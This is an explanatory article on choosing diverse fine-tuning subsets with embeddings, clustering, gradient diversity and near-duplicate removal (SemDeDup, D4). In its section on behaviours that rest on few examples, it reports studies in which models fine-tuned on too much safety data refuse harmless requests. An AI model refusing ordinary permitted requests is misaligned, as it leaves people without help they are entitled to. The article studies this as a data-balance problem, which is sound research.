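# Choosing diverse fine-tuning data for language models with embeddings, clustering and farthest-first traversal

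## What diversity-based selection is for

Diversity-based data selection methods choose a small subset of a large set of training examples so that the subset is varied or represents the whole well. Developers of language models use them mainly for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In SFT, developers then train it further on example prompts, each paired with the response it should give.

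Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, a survey of data selection for this kind of training, write the loss on one example as

L = − Σ (from j = t to n) log P(x_j | x_1, …, x_(j−1); θ)

Here x_1 to x_n are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the prompt and response together, t is the position where the response begins, and θ is the model's parameters. The prompt is context and adds nothing to the loss. The model learns to imitate responses, so an example whose response is a refusal teaches it to refuse, just as one with a recipe teaches it to write recipes.

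The pool is the full set of available examples, and the budget, k, is the number that may go into training. When selecting for diversity, an example's value depends on what else is in the subset, so a developer can't score each example separately and take the k best, as in many other kinds of selection. Two copies of an excellent example would both score highly, but the second would add almost nothing.

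### Why train on a part of the data

The most obvious reason to select a subset of the data is to save computation. For a fixed number of passes over the data, training on a tenth of the examples takes roughly a tenth of the computation. Qin and colleagues add that selection can also drop examples whose response doesn't fit the prompt, and correct the mix when some kinds of example are far more common than others.

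Diversity-based selection helps only when examples repeat each other, as they do in large pools. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, start from the observation that big instruction sets contain a lot of semantic redundancy, meaning many examples say the same thing in different words. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, measured how much data can be left out. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on between 1% and 75% of three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday reasoning. For most ways of choosing the subset, including random choice, accuracy levelled off at or before half of the data.

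They also used 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a public SFT collection that spans many subjects. OLMo 2 7B scored 62.6% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, when trained on 5% of these examples chosen by clustering, and 62.2% when trained on all 50,000. These scores are weak evidence about which examples matter, because every method at every subset size scored between 59.6% and 62.7%. Scores varied much more on HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write working Python functions. The best subset, with 25% of the data, scored 40.2% and the full set scored 45.9%, so a pool can be redundant for one ability but not for another.

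The remaining reason is balance between subjects. A random subset keeps the pool's proportions on average. If half the pool is code, about half the subset will be. Pandia and colleagues argue that a random draw from a mixture like Tülu 3 is less likely to be balanced. This worry seems overstated for large subjects, because 2,500 random examples will closely match their shares of the pool, but small subjects can easily be over- or underrepresented by chance.

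Selecting data also takes compute. Pandia and colleagues point out that most difficulty scores require training the model on the whole pool first, which uses up the compute that selection was meant to save. Their clustering method needs only a single forward pass, in which the model processes each example once without being trained on it.

### Embeddings, distance and k-means

To compare examples by meaning, a computer must represent them as numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts it treats as similar lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

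Two common measures of closeness between vectors are Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is straight-line distance, √Σ(a_i − b_i)². Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, a·b / (|a||b|), and cosine distance is one minus that. The two distances can disagree badly. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (8, 8) point the same way, so their cosine distance is 0, but their Euclidean distance is about 9.9. If every vector is first scaled to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals twice the cosine distance, so both measures rank neighbours identically.

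A distance between examples is enough to give a usable rule for diversity. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) ranks candidates by an informativeness score, then goes down the list and skips any whose cosine similarity to an already chosen example reaches a set threshold.

An invented pool of seven examples, with embeddings of only two numbers, is enough to show the rest.

| Example | Prompt | Response | Embedding |
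|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recipe for tomato soup | Gives the recipe | (1, 1) |
| B | Recipe for oleander tea | Declines, because oleander is poisonous | (2, 1) |
| C | How long to boil an egg | Answers | (1, 2) |
| D | Sort a list in Python | Writes the code | (7, 6) |
| E | Reverse a string in Python | Writes the code | (8, 6) |
| F | Fix a Python loop that never ends | Corrects the code | (8, 7) |
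| G | A pasted page of stray symbols | Asks what the user wants | (14, 0) |

K-means clustering groups points by repeatedly assigning each point to its nearest centre, then moving each centre to the average of the points assigned to it. If we split A to F into two clusters and the starting centres unluckily fall on A and B, C is nearer to A, while D, E and F are nearer to B. The centres move to (1, 1.5), the average of A and C, and to (6.25, 5), the average of the other four points. B is now nearer to the first centre, so it changes cluster. The centres then move to about (1.33, 1.33) and (7.67, 6.33). No point changes cluster after that, so the procedure stops with cooking in one cluster and code in the other.

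Neither step can increase the total squared distance from points to their centres, so the procedure always converges. It may converge on a poor grouping, so people usually run it from several random starts. The k in "k-means" is the number of clusters, which need not equal the budget. Pandia and colleagues set the two equal, making as many clusters as they want examples and drawing one at random from each.

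### Spread and coverage

Researchers use "diversity" for two aims, spread and coverage. Spread is how far apart the chosen examples are, and coverage is how well they represent the whole pool.

A standard measure of spread is the smallest distance between any two chosen examples. Finding the subset of a required size that makes this distance as large as possible is a classical problem, usually called max-min diversity (*Fair Diversity Maximization via Local Search*, 2026). With the seven examples and a budget of two, the answer is C and G, which lie 13.2 apart. One of them is a page of stray symbols, and neither contains code.

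Facility location, one of the best-known formulas for coverage, adds up each pool example's similarity to the most similar chosen example. If we use distances instead, a smaller total is better, and the best pair is A and E. The distances from the seven examples to their nearest chosen example then total 12.5, compared with 26.3 for C and G. A represents cooking and E represents code, but G is far from both.

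Kaushal, Ramakrishnan and Iyer (2022) distinguish spread from coverage in *Submodlib*, a software library for this kind of selection. A spread score depends only on the chosen examples, whereas a coverage score also depends on the ones left out, so choosing an outlier raises the spread score but barely changes the coverage score. They call spread "diversity" and coverage "representation", and use "coverage" for functions that count how many listed concepts a subset contains. *A Unified Multi-Faceted Video Summarization System* (2017) illustrates the difference with photographs. The five most mutually different images included one of a hand over the camera, while the representative summary took one image from each cluster and left that one out.

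The two aims overlap in practice because some measures of coverage are sensitive to outliers. The covering radius is the largest distance from any example in the pool to its nearest chosen example, so it depends entirely on the example that is farthest from the chosen set. In the toy pool, that tends to be G. The pair with the smallest covering radius is D and G, at 7.8, which leaves out cooking. This matters for farthest-first traversal, the greedy rule that always adds the example farthest from those already chosen, because its guarantee is about the covering radius.

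Papers on fine-tuning often blur the distinction between coverage and spread. *MADS* (2026) describes "diversity and coverage" together as picking the points most distinct from those already selected, which is spread. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), on choosing varied personas for creative writing, treats coverage and max-min dispersion as separate problems with separate algorithms. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) builds both into one measure by combining the distances between samples with the density of the region around them.

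Whether coverage or spread trains a better model seems to depend on the data pool and how much of it is selected. The most direct comparisons come from image recognition. In *MILO*, Killamsetty, Evfimievski and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on fixed subsets of CIFAR100, a standard set of labelled pictures. Coverage functions did better when the subset was 10% of the data or less, and spread functions did better at 30% or more. Their explanation is that coverage favours dense regions, where the easier examples are, and spread favours harder ones. *Learning From Less Data* (2019) found that redundancy mattered. Spread worked better on two-class problems full of near-identical pictures, and coverage worked better on sets with many classes and little repetition, where spread mostly selected outliers. These thresholds may not hold for language models, but fine-tuning subsets are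 usually small, which is some reason to lean towards coverage.

### Other grounds for choosing

Diversity competes with other selection criteria, and most working systems combine them. Selection by quality keeps examples with a clear prompt and a correct response, regardless of what else is in the subset. Selection by difficulty keeps examples that are hard for the model, such as those whose text it predicts badly. Selection by similarity to a target task keeps examples that resemble a small set the developer cares about. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) classifies relevance to a desired skill as "importance", alongside quality and diversity. Kaushal and colleagues note that developers can use such targeting to find examples of rare classes on which a model does badly.

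Selecting examples by difficulty has been studied longest in image classification, and it has transferred poorly. Pandia and colleagues tried five difficulty scores on their three question sets and found that random choice was consistently competitive and often best. They then compared how each subset and its pool were distributed over clusters. Random subsets matched the pool most closely, and across methods and subset sizes, subsets that matched it less closely tended to give lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Subset size probably explains some of that correlation, because a subset holding three quarters of the pool will both resemble it and train a better model. A subset of only hard examples can be unevenly spread over the clusters, and their results fit the view that this hurts accuracy, though they leave causation open.

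### Behaviours that rest on few examples

The toy pool also shows a problem that neither aim solves. A and E cover both subjects, but neither is a refusal. C and G also leave out the refusal, B. B sits among the recipes because its prompt is about a recipe, and its position does not reflect that its response declines. Besides whether these methods beat random sampling, a second question is therefore whether a subset that covers every subject also keeps the behaviours that only a small share of examples teach.

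Refusing harmful requests is one such behaviour. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) added safety examples to ordinary instruction data, in amounts such as 500 and 2,000, and made responses less harmful with little change in general ability. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing that line of work, reports that making safety examples about 5% of the training data is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Too much safety data made the models in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* refuse harmless requests. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), models likewise rejected more harmless requests as the number of safety examples grew, while the safety gains shrank. Selection can therefore do damage by either raising or lowering the share of refusals in the data.

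"Benign refusal" can mean either a refusal that is proper or the refusal of a benign prompt, which is a mistake. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the second sense when it reports a benign refusal rate, which should be low. Here, "appropriate refusal" means declining a request that should be declined because it is harmful, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities. "Over-refusal" means declining a harmless request that the model could have met. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* warns that models trained to decline may start rejecting benign questions that only look like ones they should decline.

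The same worry applies to well-calibrated uncertainty. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Part of calibration is abstention, which means saying that it does not know, or that a question has no answer, instead of guessing. Suppose 50 of 50,000 examples show abstention, scattered over many subjects, and we select 2,500. A random subset includes each abstention with a chance of 1 in 20, so it holds two or three on average and has about an 8% chance of holding none. Now suppose we make 2,500 clusters of 20 and draw one example from each. If every abstention shares its cluster with 19 ordinary answers, its chance is still 1 in 20, so covering the subjects does not make it more likely to be selected. If the abstentions were instead worded so alike that all 50 formed a single cluster, exactly one would be selected.

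The usual evaluations would not reveal such a loss. On Tülu 3, Pandia and colleagues tested knowledge, reasoning and code. *T-SHIRT* (2025), which selects data by quality, lists as a limitation that it does not address security concerns, and it leaves selection for safety and trustworthiness to future work. Qin and colleagues similarly complain that most selection methods do not account for bias and fairness and that the usual evaluations do not cover them.

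## Turning each example into a vector

Each vector in the toy pool described only the prompt, which is one of several choices a developer makes before selection starts. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) studies the vectors separately from the selection rule, because changing either can change which examples end up in the subset.

### Prompt, response or both

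Suppose a pool contains the question "Can I eat the red berries on the bush in my garden?" three times, each with a different response. The coordinates are again invented.

| Response | Behaviour | Prompt alone | Prompt and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, those are redcurrants." | Complies | (3, 4) | (3.0, 4.2) |
| "I can't identify plants for eating." | Refuses | (3, 4) | (3.6, 3.6) |
| "I don't know. Some poisonous berries are red." | Abstains | (3, 4) | (3.4, 3.3) |

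Embedding the prompt alone gives three identical vectors, so any selection rule that uses only the vectors treats these examples as copies. Once one is in the subset, the other two are at distance zero from it and count as fully covered. File order or a random draw then determines which behaviour the model learns. Embedding the response as well gives three different vectors, though they are still close together because the examples share a question.

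Embedding only the response would put refusals on many subjects in one cluster, because "I can't help with that" is the same text whatever the request was about. A rule that draws one example per cluster might then keep only one of those refusals.

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, compared embedding the prompt, the response, and both together. Their method, RDS+, starts with a few examples of a target test and cycles through them, adding the most similar example from the pool each time. For each of seven tests, they selected 10,000 of 200,000 examples and trained Llama 2 7B on them. The average score was 46.4 with prompt and response together, 45.1 with the response alone and 43.2 with the prompt alone, compared with 40.9 for random selection. They were surprised that responses did so well, because many contain little information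 about the task, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

Every score except the random baseline comes from one training run, so the gap between 46.4 and 45.1 may be noise. Embedding prompts alone still looks like a poor default, but the evidence is indirect because RDS+ selects examples for similarity to a target rather than for diversity.

Some methods change what a prompt's vector describes. *Instruction Embedding* (2024) trains embeddings to reflect the task an instruction sets rather than its overall meaning. The paper split a pool into 600 clusters, fine-tuned Llama 2 on the example nearest each centre, and got better results with task embeddings than with ordinary text embeddings. Task embeddings still wouldn't separate the three berry examples, which share an instruction. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) samples several responses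 to each instruction from a model, embeds them, and prefers instructions whose responses lie far apart in several directions. Its vectors describe what a model might answer, not the answer in the training data, so this score can't separate the berry examples either.

### Which model, and how to pool its output

A sentence-embedding model is trained to put related texts close together. The alternative is to use the hidden states of an ordinary language model, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

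Ivison and colleagues found that hidden states worked better than embedding models for selecting data. In the same test, hidden states averaged 46.4. NV-Embed-v2, then at the top of a public leaderboard for embedding models, averaged 42.7, and the much smaller GTR-base averaged 42.1. With all 5.8 million examples to select from, hidden states rose to 50.5 and GTR-base to 46.4, while NV-Embed-v2 fell to 41.6. A high leaderboard rank is therefore a poor guide to which model will select training data well.

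The hidden states can come from a different model than the one the developer plans to train, even a much smaller one. Ivison and colleagues tested every pairing of eight selecting models with eight trained models. Averaged over the trained models, scores ranged only from 60.5 with Llama 2 13B as the selector to 63.0 with Llama 2 7B. Selecting with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 61.9.

Hidden states come one per token, so the developer has to pool them into a single vector. One option is to keep only the last token's state, and another is to average all of them equally. RDS+ uses a weighted average:

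w_i = i / (1 + 2 + … + L), embedding = Σ w_i h_i

Here h_i is the last-layer hidden state of token i, and L is the number of tokens. Later tokens get larger weights because this kind of model computes each token's state only from that token and earlier ones, so later states can reflect more of the text. In the test above, the weighted average scored 46.4, the equal average 45.8 and the last token alone 45.4, which are small differences for single runs.

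Pooling matters more for short responses. If a 20-token refusal follows a 100-token prompt, the refusal gets 17% of the weight with equal weights and 30% with rising weights. A 300-token answer to the same prompt gets 75% and 94%, respectively. The prompt's tokens have the same hidden states in both examples because those states can't depend on later tokens, so giving the prompt a large share of the weight makes the two vectors more similar. Refusals and admissions of ignorance can be very short, in which case their averaged vectors mostly reflect their prompts.

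Truncation can remove the response entirely. Ivison and colleagues cut each example at 2,048 tokens, so if a prompt contains a 3,000-token document, the whole response is lost and the vector represents only the prompt. This is a problem for examples of abstention, because a long document that doesn't answer the question is a natural setting for them. Shortening the document to keep the response would avoid this.

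A higher token limit doesn't always improve selection. Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested several limits with one encoder (the model that computes the vectors) in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, and 2,048 tokens gave the best trained model.

The last routine step is to normalise each vector, usually to length 1, so that only its direction remains. Shu and colleagues simplified the vectors much further by keeping only the sign of each number, which turned each pool vector into a list of plus and minus ones. Selecting 50,000 examples with these sign vectors gave 87.72% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 87.64% with the full vectors. The researchers concluded that the vectors hold a lot of redundant information.

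### Removing redundancy

Their first remedy is whitening. It subtracts the mean vector ē from every embedding, finds the directions along which the pool varies, and rescales each so that the variance is 1. If C is the covariance matrix of the embeddings and C = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the directions and Λ holds the variance along each, then

ẽ = (e − ē) W_β, with W = UΛ^(−1/2)

W_β keeps only the first β columns of W, which correspond to the directions with the most variance. Suppose subject has a standard deviation of 10 and tone has a standard deviation of 0.5. Before whitening, a gap of 5 in subject is much larger than a gap of 1 in tone. Whitening divides each gap by its standard deviation, so the subject gap becomes 0.5 and the tone gap becomes 2.

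Their second remedy is random projection, which multiplies hidden states by a matrix of random numbers to shorten them while roughly preserving the angles between them. They shorten the hidden states from the last 18 layers of an encoder this way and join the results into one vector of the original length. Since the projection roughly preserves similarities, any gain probably comes from including more layers.

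They tested both on a pool of 2 million SFT examples, using Ling-mini-2.0, a 16-billion-parameter model. Like RDS+, their method picks the pool examples most similar to a few examples from each test. Each score below is an average across four tests, covering mathematics, knowledge, coding and reasoning, and each result comes from five runs. The two fixed-width rows are averages of scores that Shu and colleagues list separately.

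| Training data | 70,000 chosen | 100,000 chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.58 | 82.55 |
| RDS+ | 82.60 | 82.28 |
| Random projection of 18 layers | 83.26 | 83.31 |
| Whitening, better width for each test | 83.96 | 83.86 |
| Whitening, 512 numbers throughout | 83.27 | 82.00 |
| Whitening, 1,024 numbers throughout | 82.97 | 83.16 |
| All 2 million examples | 83.25 | 83.25 |

With the same width used on every test, whitening at best roughly matches training on the full pool, and at 100,000 examples the narrower width does worse than random selection. The paper's headline gain of 0.71 points over the full pool, with 3.5% of the data, comes from taking the better of two widths on each test. The more robust result in this table is that training on even a random 3.5% of the pool scores within a point of training on all of it.

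The results didn't carry over well to a smaller model. With Qwen2.5-7B and 40,000 examples from Tülu 3, random selection averaged 67.64, RDS+ 67.65 and random projection 69.73. Selecting the longest responses scored 73.62, although the same method was by far the worst on the 16B model.

Whitening could help or hurt rare behaviours. Suppose a fraction p of the examples in the pool are refusals, and they differ from everything else by a gap g along one direction. If nothing else varies along that direction, its variance is p(1 − p)g². At p = 0.1% that is only about 0.001g², so whitening may discard the direction for its low variance. If the direction is kept, rescaling turns the gap into about 32 standard deviations, which puts refusals far from everything else. Real directions are messier than this, and Shu and colleagues didn't test refusals.

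### Gradient vectors

Embeddings place examples by what their text is like. Gradients place them by how they would change the model. The gradient of the loss on an example lists how fast that loss changes as each parameter changes, and a training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If one small step on example z, with learning rate η, changes the parameters from θ to θ′, the loss on another example z′ falls by about

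ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ∇ℓ(z; θ) · ∇ℓ(z′; θ)

Two examples with similar gradients teach the model similar things. The SFT loss measures how well the model predicts the response given its prompt, so the three berry examples would generally have three different gradients.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, asked whether diverse gradients predict how well a trained model generalises. A gradient has one number per parameter, which would be unmanageable for a large model, so they used a small model with half a billion parameters, scaled each gradient to length 1 and shortened it to 1,024 numbers by random projection. They stacked the n resulting vectors into a matrix G and computed K = GGᵀ/n. Their measure is

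G-Vendi = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of K. It works roughly as a count of distinct directions. Four examples with mutually perpendicular gradients score 4, and two pairs of identical gradients score 2.

Jung and colleagues generated 1.5 million synthetic examples each for mathematics and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They drew 300 subsets of varying diversity, trained a model on each and tested it on seven unfamiliar benchmarks per task. They measured diversity by applying the same formula to gradients and to embeddings from a model 14 times larger than the one that supplied the gradients. In mathematics, the rank correlation between diversity and performance was 0.90 for gradients and 0.75 for embeddings. In natural language inference, it was 0.89 and 0.84, so embeddings predicted performance fairly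 well there.

A further experiment suggests why gradients did better. It compared two sets of mathematics problems. The first had more varied reasoning, because it started from 10,000 seed problems but only 100 personas (short descriptions of people used to vary the writing). The second started from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. With 10,000 training examples, the first set led to a score of 54.8 and the second to 38.2. Gradient diversity was also higher for the first set (63.2 against 51.9), but embedding diversity was lower (22.0 against 24.5), apparently because it reflected the changes in characters and settings.

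This is good evidence that semantic variety can be the wrong kind of variety, at least for reasoning. Jung and colleagues didn't test refusals or uncertainty. The choice of small model matters somewhat. When they took gradients from a version without instruction tuning, the correlation in mathematics fell from 0.90 to 0.77.

Gradients don't always work better than embeddings. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* also tested LESS, a gradient method for picking examples that help on a target task. LESS averaged 44.2, compared with 46.4 for plain hidden states, and needed too much compute to run on the full pool of 5.8 million examples. But *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) found that distances between gradient-based vectors strongly predicted performance when selecting for a target. Shu and colleagues consider it an open question whether gradients or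 embeddings are better, which seems right.

### What embeddings miss

Texts can be close in subject and wording yet opposite in meaning. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) compared "Global warming is real" with three other sentences using MPNet, a widely used embedding model. The sentence calling global warming a hoax was closer (cosine similarity 0.81) than the one saying there is no doubt that it is real (0.78). The one saying there isn't enough evidence to claim so scored 0.72. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models fail a simple three-sentence test of this kind.

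Newer and larger models have similar trouble with stance. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested how well models find arguments for or against a claim. Even though the request stated which side to find, 39.7% of the arguments that Qwen3-Embedding-8B retrieved were about the right claim but took the wrong side.

The reason seems to be that similarity largely follows wording. Changing one word can reverse an instruction, while a faithful paraphrase replaces most of the words. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) made 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction, and their cosine similarities to the originals ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997. Fifteen faithful rewrites had almost the same range, from 0.869 to 0.993. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. Weakening "must" to "should"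 was among the worst cases, and in one of the two test sets every such edit scored higher than every faithful rewrite.

A common filter for redundant documents, set to a similarity threshold of 0.95, dropped the disagreeing document 20% to 90% of the time, depending on the embedding model.

Frias also found evidence that embeddings capture differences in meaning, but differences in wording outweigh them. When the reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original, the two best of nine configurations separated them fairly well, scoring 0.79 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study has only ten pairs per condition and a single author, but it fits the other results.

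Expressed certainty is harder still to detect. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, treat it as separate from content, since "X may cause Y" and "X causes Y" express the same connection with different confidence. They tested existing certainty classifiers, which score each text on its own, on sentences whose certainty they had deliberately shifted. The classifiers scored nearly everything high and didn't reliably detect the shifts. People find this hard too, and agreement between human judges was only about 0.25, where 1 would be perfect.

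None of these experiments compared refusals with compliant answers. A refusal usually shares few words with the answer it replaces, so an embedding that includes the response should separate the two better than it separates "must" from "should". Hedging is more worrying, because "The bridge opened in 1894" and "The bridge probably opened in 1894" differ by only one word.

Training can make embeddings more sensitive to negation and stance, but it can also worsen other results. Truong and colleagues trained MPNet on negated and hedged versions of sentences. The similarity between "Global warming is real" and the hoax sentence fell to 0.39, and the score on a negation retrieval test rose from 8.1 to 40.6, where chance is 25. But the score on general clustering tests fell from 43.7 to 36.9, which matters when selecting data by cluster. In Sparacino and colleagues' tests, training cut the stance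 errors of Qwen3-Embedding-8B from 39.7% to 2%, but on another test set it raised the share of arguments about the wrong claim from 5.6% to 12.9%.

### What coverage can promise

Suppose a subset has covering radius r, so that every example in the pool lies within r of a chosen one. If every refusal lies farther than r from every example that isn't a refusal, the subset must contain a refusal, because nothing else is near enough to cover one. If each refusal has a compliant example within r, a subset can reach the same radius without any refusals. Coverage therefore guarantees that a subset includes both kinds of example only when their vectors are more than r apart, and the same holds for any other difference between examples.

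The berry examples fall short of this at a radius of 1. With their responses included, the compliant answer is 0.85 from the refusal and 0.98 from the abstention, and the refusal and abstention are 0.36 apart, so any one of the three can represent the other two. A subset would have to contain all three only if the radius were below 0.36. In a large pool with a small budget, the distances between subjects will probably determine the radius, and it will be much too wide to separate answers to the same question.

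Facility location gives an even weaker guarantee, because a subset can have a high total similarity to the full dataset even if a few refusals are unlike any selected example. Before relying on either measure, a developer could embed pairs of examples with the same prompt but different behaviour and check how far apart they are.

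## Removing near-duplicates with SemDeDup and D4

The most cautious way to use the vectors is to remove only the examples that nearly repeat others. A program can find exact copies by comparing text, without embeddings. MinHash, the usual next step, finds texts that share many short runs of words or characters, but it misses texts that say the same thing in different words. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) used embeddings to find those as well. In web text, the closest matches were mostly templates, such as placeholder pages that differed only in a person's name.

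### How SemDeDup works

1. Embed every example and scale each vector to length 1.
2. Group the vectors into clusters with k-means.
3. Within each cluster, sort the examples by distance from the centre, farthest first.
4. Go down the list and compute each example's cosine similarity to every example above it.
5. Remove the example if any of those similarities exceeds 1 − ε.

The threshold ε is the cosine distance within which two examples count as duplicates. If ε is 0.05, SemDeDup removes an example when its cosine similarity to an earlier one is above 0.95.

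Because of the sorting order, the member of a duplicate pair that lies farther from the centre is kept. This choice hardly mattered when Abbas and colleagues removed 60% of a large image collection and trained a classifier on the rest. Accuracy was 66.90% when they kept the farthest member, 66.90% when they kept a random one and 66.73% when they kept the nearest. The choice could matter more in fine-tuning, where two near-duplicates may have responses that show different behaviour.

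A less obvious flaw is that step 4 compares each example with everything above it, including examples already removed. Suppose three vectors point at angles of 0°, 15° and 30°, come up in that order, and ε is 0.05. The second has a similarity of 0.97 to the first, so it is removed. The third has a similarity of only 0.87 to the first, but it is removed too because its similarity to the second is 0.97, even though the second is already gone. The procedure can reduce a long chain of such examples to a single one that is unlike most of those removed.

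Comparing each example only with those already kept avoids this. Every removed example then has a kept example within cosine distance ε, so the covering radius is at most ε.

### Why clustering comes first

Comparing every pair among a million examples takes about 500 billion similarity computations. If k-means makes 1,000 equal clusters, each holds 1,000 examples and about 500,000 pairs, so comparing examples only within their own cluster takes about 500 million computations. In general, k equal clusters reduce the number of comparisons by a factor of about k.

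K-means also requires comparisons, because each round compares every example with every centre. Twenty rounds would take 20 billion comparisons here, so the total number of comparisons falls about 24-fold. On LAION-440M, a collection of 440 million captioned images, Abbas and colleagues found that going from 10,000 to 70,000 clusters halved the time for comparing pairs but raised the clustering time from under 3 hours to 9.

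SemDeDup also misses duplicates that fall into different clusters. Abbas and colleagues estimated how many by extending the search to each cluster's 20 nearest clusters. With 50,000 clusters, SemDeDup had found about 95% of the duplicates when ε was small enough to keep 63% of the images, and 89% when a larger ε kept 40%.

On LAION-440M, removing half of the images with SemDeDup lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, by less than half a point. The results for text were more modest. Abbas and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on C4, a public collection of web pages, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. After one pass over all the data, perplexity on a set of instructions with answers was 29.60. Keeping 80% of the data raised it to 30.98 with SemDeDup and 31.65 with random removal, so SemDeDup did less harm than random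 removal but still made the model worse. They claim that the SemDeDup subset matches a MinHash baseline that kept 96% of the data, but they report a perplexity of 29.79 for that baseline, which is clearly better. Training for longer on heavily reduced data recovered the full-data result with 10% to 15% less computation.

### SSL prototypes and duplicate-driven clusters

"SSL prototypes" pruning removes typical examples rather than duplicates. SSL stands for self-supervised learning, the training without labels that produced the embeddings in the original work on images. The method clusters the embeddings and discards the examples closest to a cluster centre first. These examples resemble many others, so removing them should do little harm to the model.

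In the toy pool's two clusters, A and E are each 0.47 from their own cluster's centre and the other four points are 0.75 from theirs, so SSL prototypes would remove A and E first. Facility location picked the same two as the best representatives of the pool. SSL prototypes therefore strongly favours spread over coverage.

In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) found that templates interfere with this method. When they clustered web text, some clusters consisted almost entirely of one template, such as automatically generated advertisements for Nike shoes or pages about suspended Californian companies. K-means tends to put centres where points are dense, so templates leave fewer centres for ordinary text. If four of ten centres fall on templates, for example, the other six must cover all the ordinary documents, and unrelated subjects end up sharing a centre. A document's distance from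 that centre is then a poor guide to how typical it is of its subject.

D4, short for Document De-Duplication and Diversification, removes the duplicates before looking for typical documents:

1. Run SemDeDup on the whole pool and keep a share R_dedup.
2. Cluster the remaining documents again from scratch.
3. Discard those nearest the new centres and keep a share R_proto.

The share that survives overall is

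R = R_dedup × R_proto

With 1,000,000 documents and R_dedup = 0.75, D4's first step removes 250,000 documents as duplicates and leaves 750,000. To reach an overall R of 0.25, R_proto must be 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. The last step then discards 500,000 documents for being typical, twice as many as the first step removed, and leaves 250,000.

Tirumala and colleagues used 0.75 throughout because heavier deduplication generally removed more than templates and semantic duplicates. When they skipped D4's second step and kept the original clusters, perplexity was significantly worse, which supports their explanation that duplicates distort the clusters.

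### What D4 achieved in pretraining

Tirumala and colleagues tested D4 on pretraining in 2023. They trained models from OPT, Meta's open language model family, with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens and with 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They had already applied MinHash to the pool, so any gain from D4 was in addition to that from ordinary deduplication. In the main experiments, the amount of training text was the same with or without selection. At R = 0.25, D4 chose that amount from a pool four times as large.

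The 6.7B-parameter model trained on documents selected by D4 needed about 20% fewer updates to match the perplexity of a model trained on random documents. At the end of training, its average accuracy on 16 language tasks was 2% higher. The reduction in updates would have saved about 4,300 GPU hours, while embedding the documents took 888. The 6.7B comparison used only one training run per method, but the 1.3B results, with three runs each, showed a similar advantage.

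Repeating selected text also worked better than Tirumala and colleagues expected. They trained the 1.3B model on 40 billion tokens in three ways and measured perplexity:

| Training text | Text from outside web crawls | Instructions with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random, all new | 16.27 | 14.19 |
| Random half, seen twice | 16.39 | 14.37 |
| Half chosen by D4, seen twice | 16.10 | 13.85 |

Two passes over the half of the data chosen by D4 gave better results than one pass over all of it. With close to five passes, though, results were worse than with new, randomly selected text. For any one selection method, new text was usually at least as good as repeated text.

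Perplexity on ordinary web pages got worse under every selection method, while perplexity on most other text improved. The web test pages lay very close to the training pages, in the dense regions that selection thins out, and perplexity worsened most on the pages nearest the training data. Tirumala and colleagues argue that web perplexity is a poor measure of quality because, across their models, it was slightly negatively correlated with task accuracy. That argument is reasonable for pretraining, but the result still shows that removing typical examples makes the model worse at the most common kind of text.

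### Moving the method to fine-tuning data

None of these experiments fine-tuned a model. The "instructions with answers" score measures how well a pretrained model predicts fine-tuning data, so it is weak evidence about the effects of fine-tuning on a subset of such data chosen with D4.

Fine-tuning pools are much smaller than the roughly 600 million documents Tirumala and colleagues started with. *INFUSER* (2026) counts 2,152,112 examples in the public SFT mixture that Ai2 released with its Olmo 3 model. Comparing every pair would take about 2.3 trillion comparisons, or roughly 3.6 × 10^15 arithmetic operations with vectors of 768 numbers, which one modern GPU can do in minutes. A developer can therefore check the whole pool without missing duplicates that clustering would separate. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which built a set of over 5 million prompts for image generators, used an intermediate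 approach, removing duplicates within 128 groups and then making another pass across groups.

Templates are harder to handle. A thousand crawled web pages from one template are usually junk, but in fine-tuning data a template often defines a task, such as "Translate this sentence into Italian", and the model has to learn from the text that fills it. *Fine-T2I* rejected MinHash because prompts with the same phrasing often differed in critical details.

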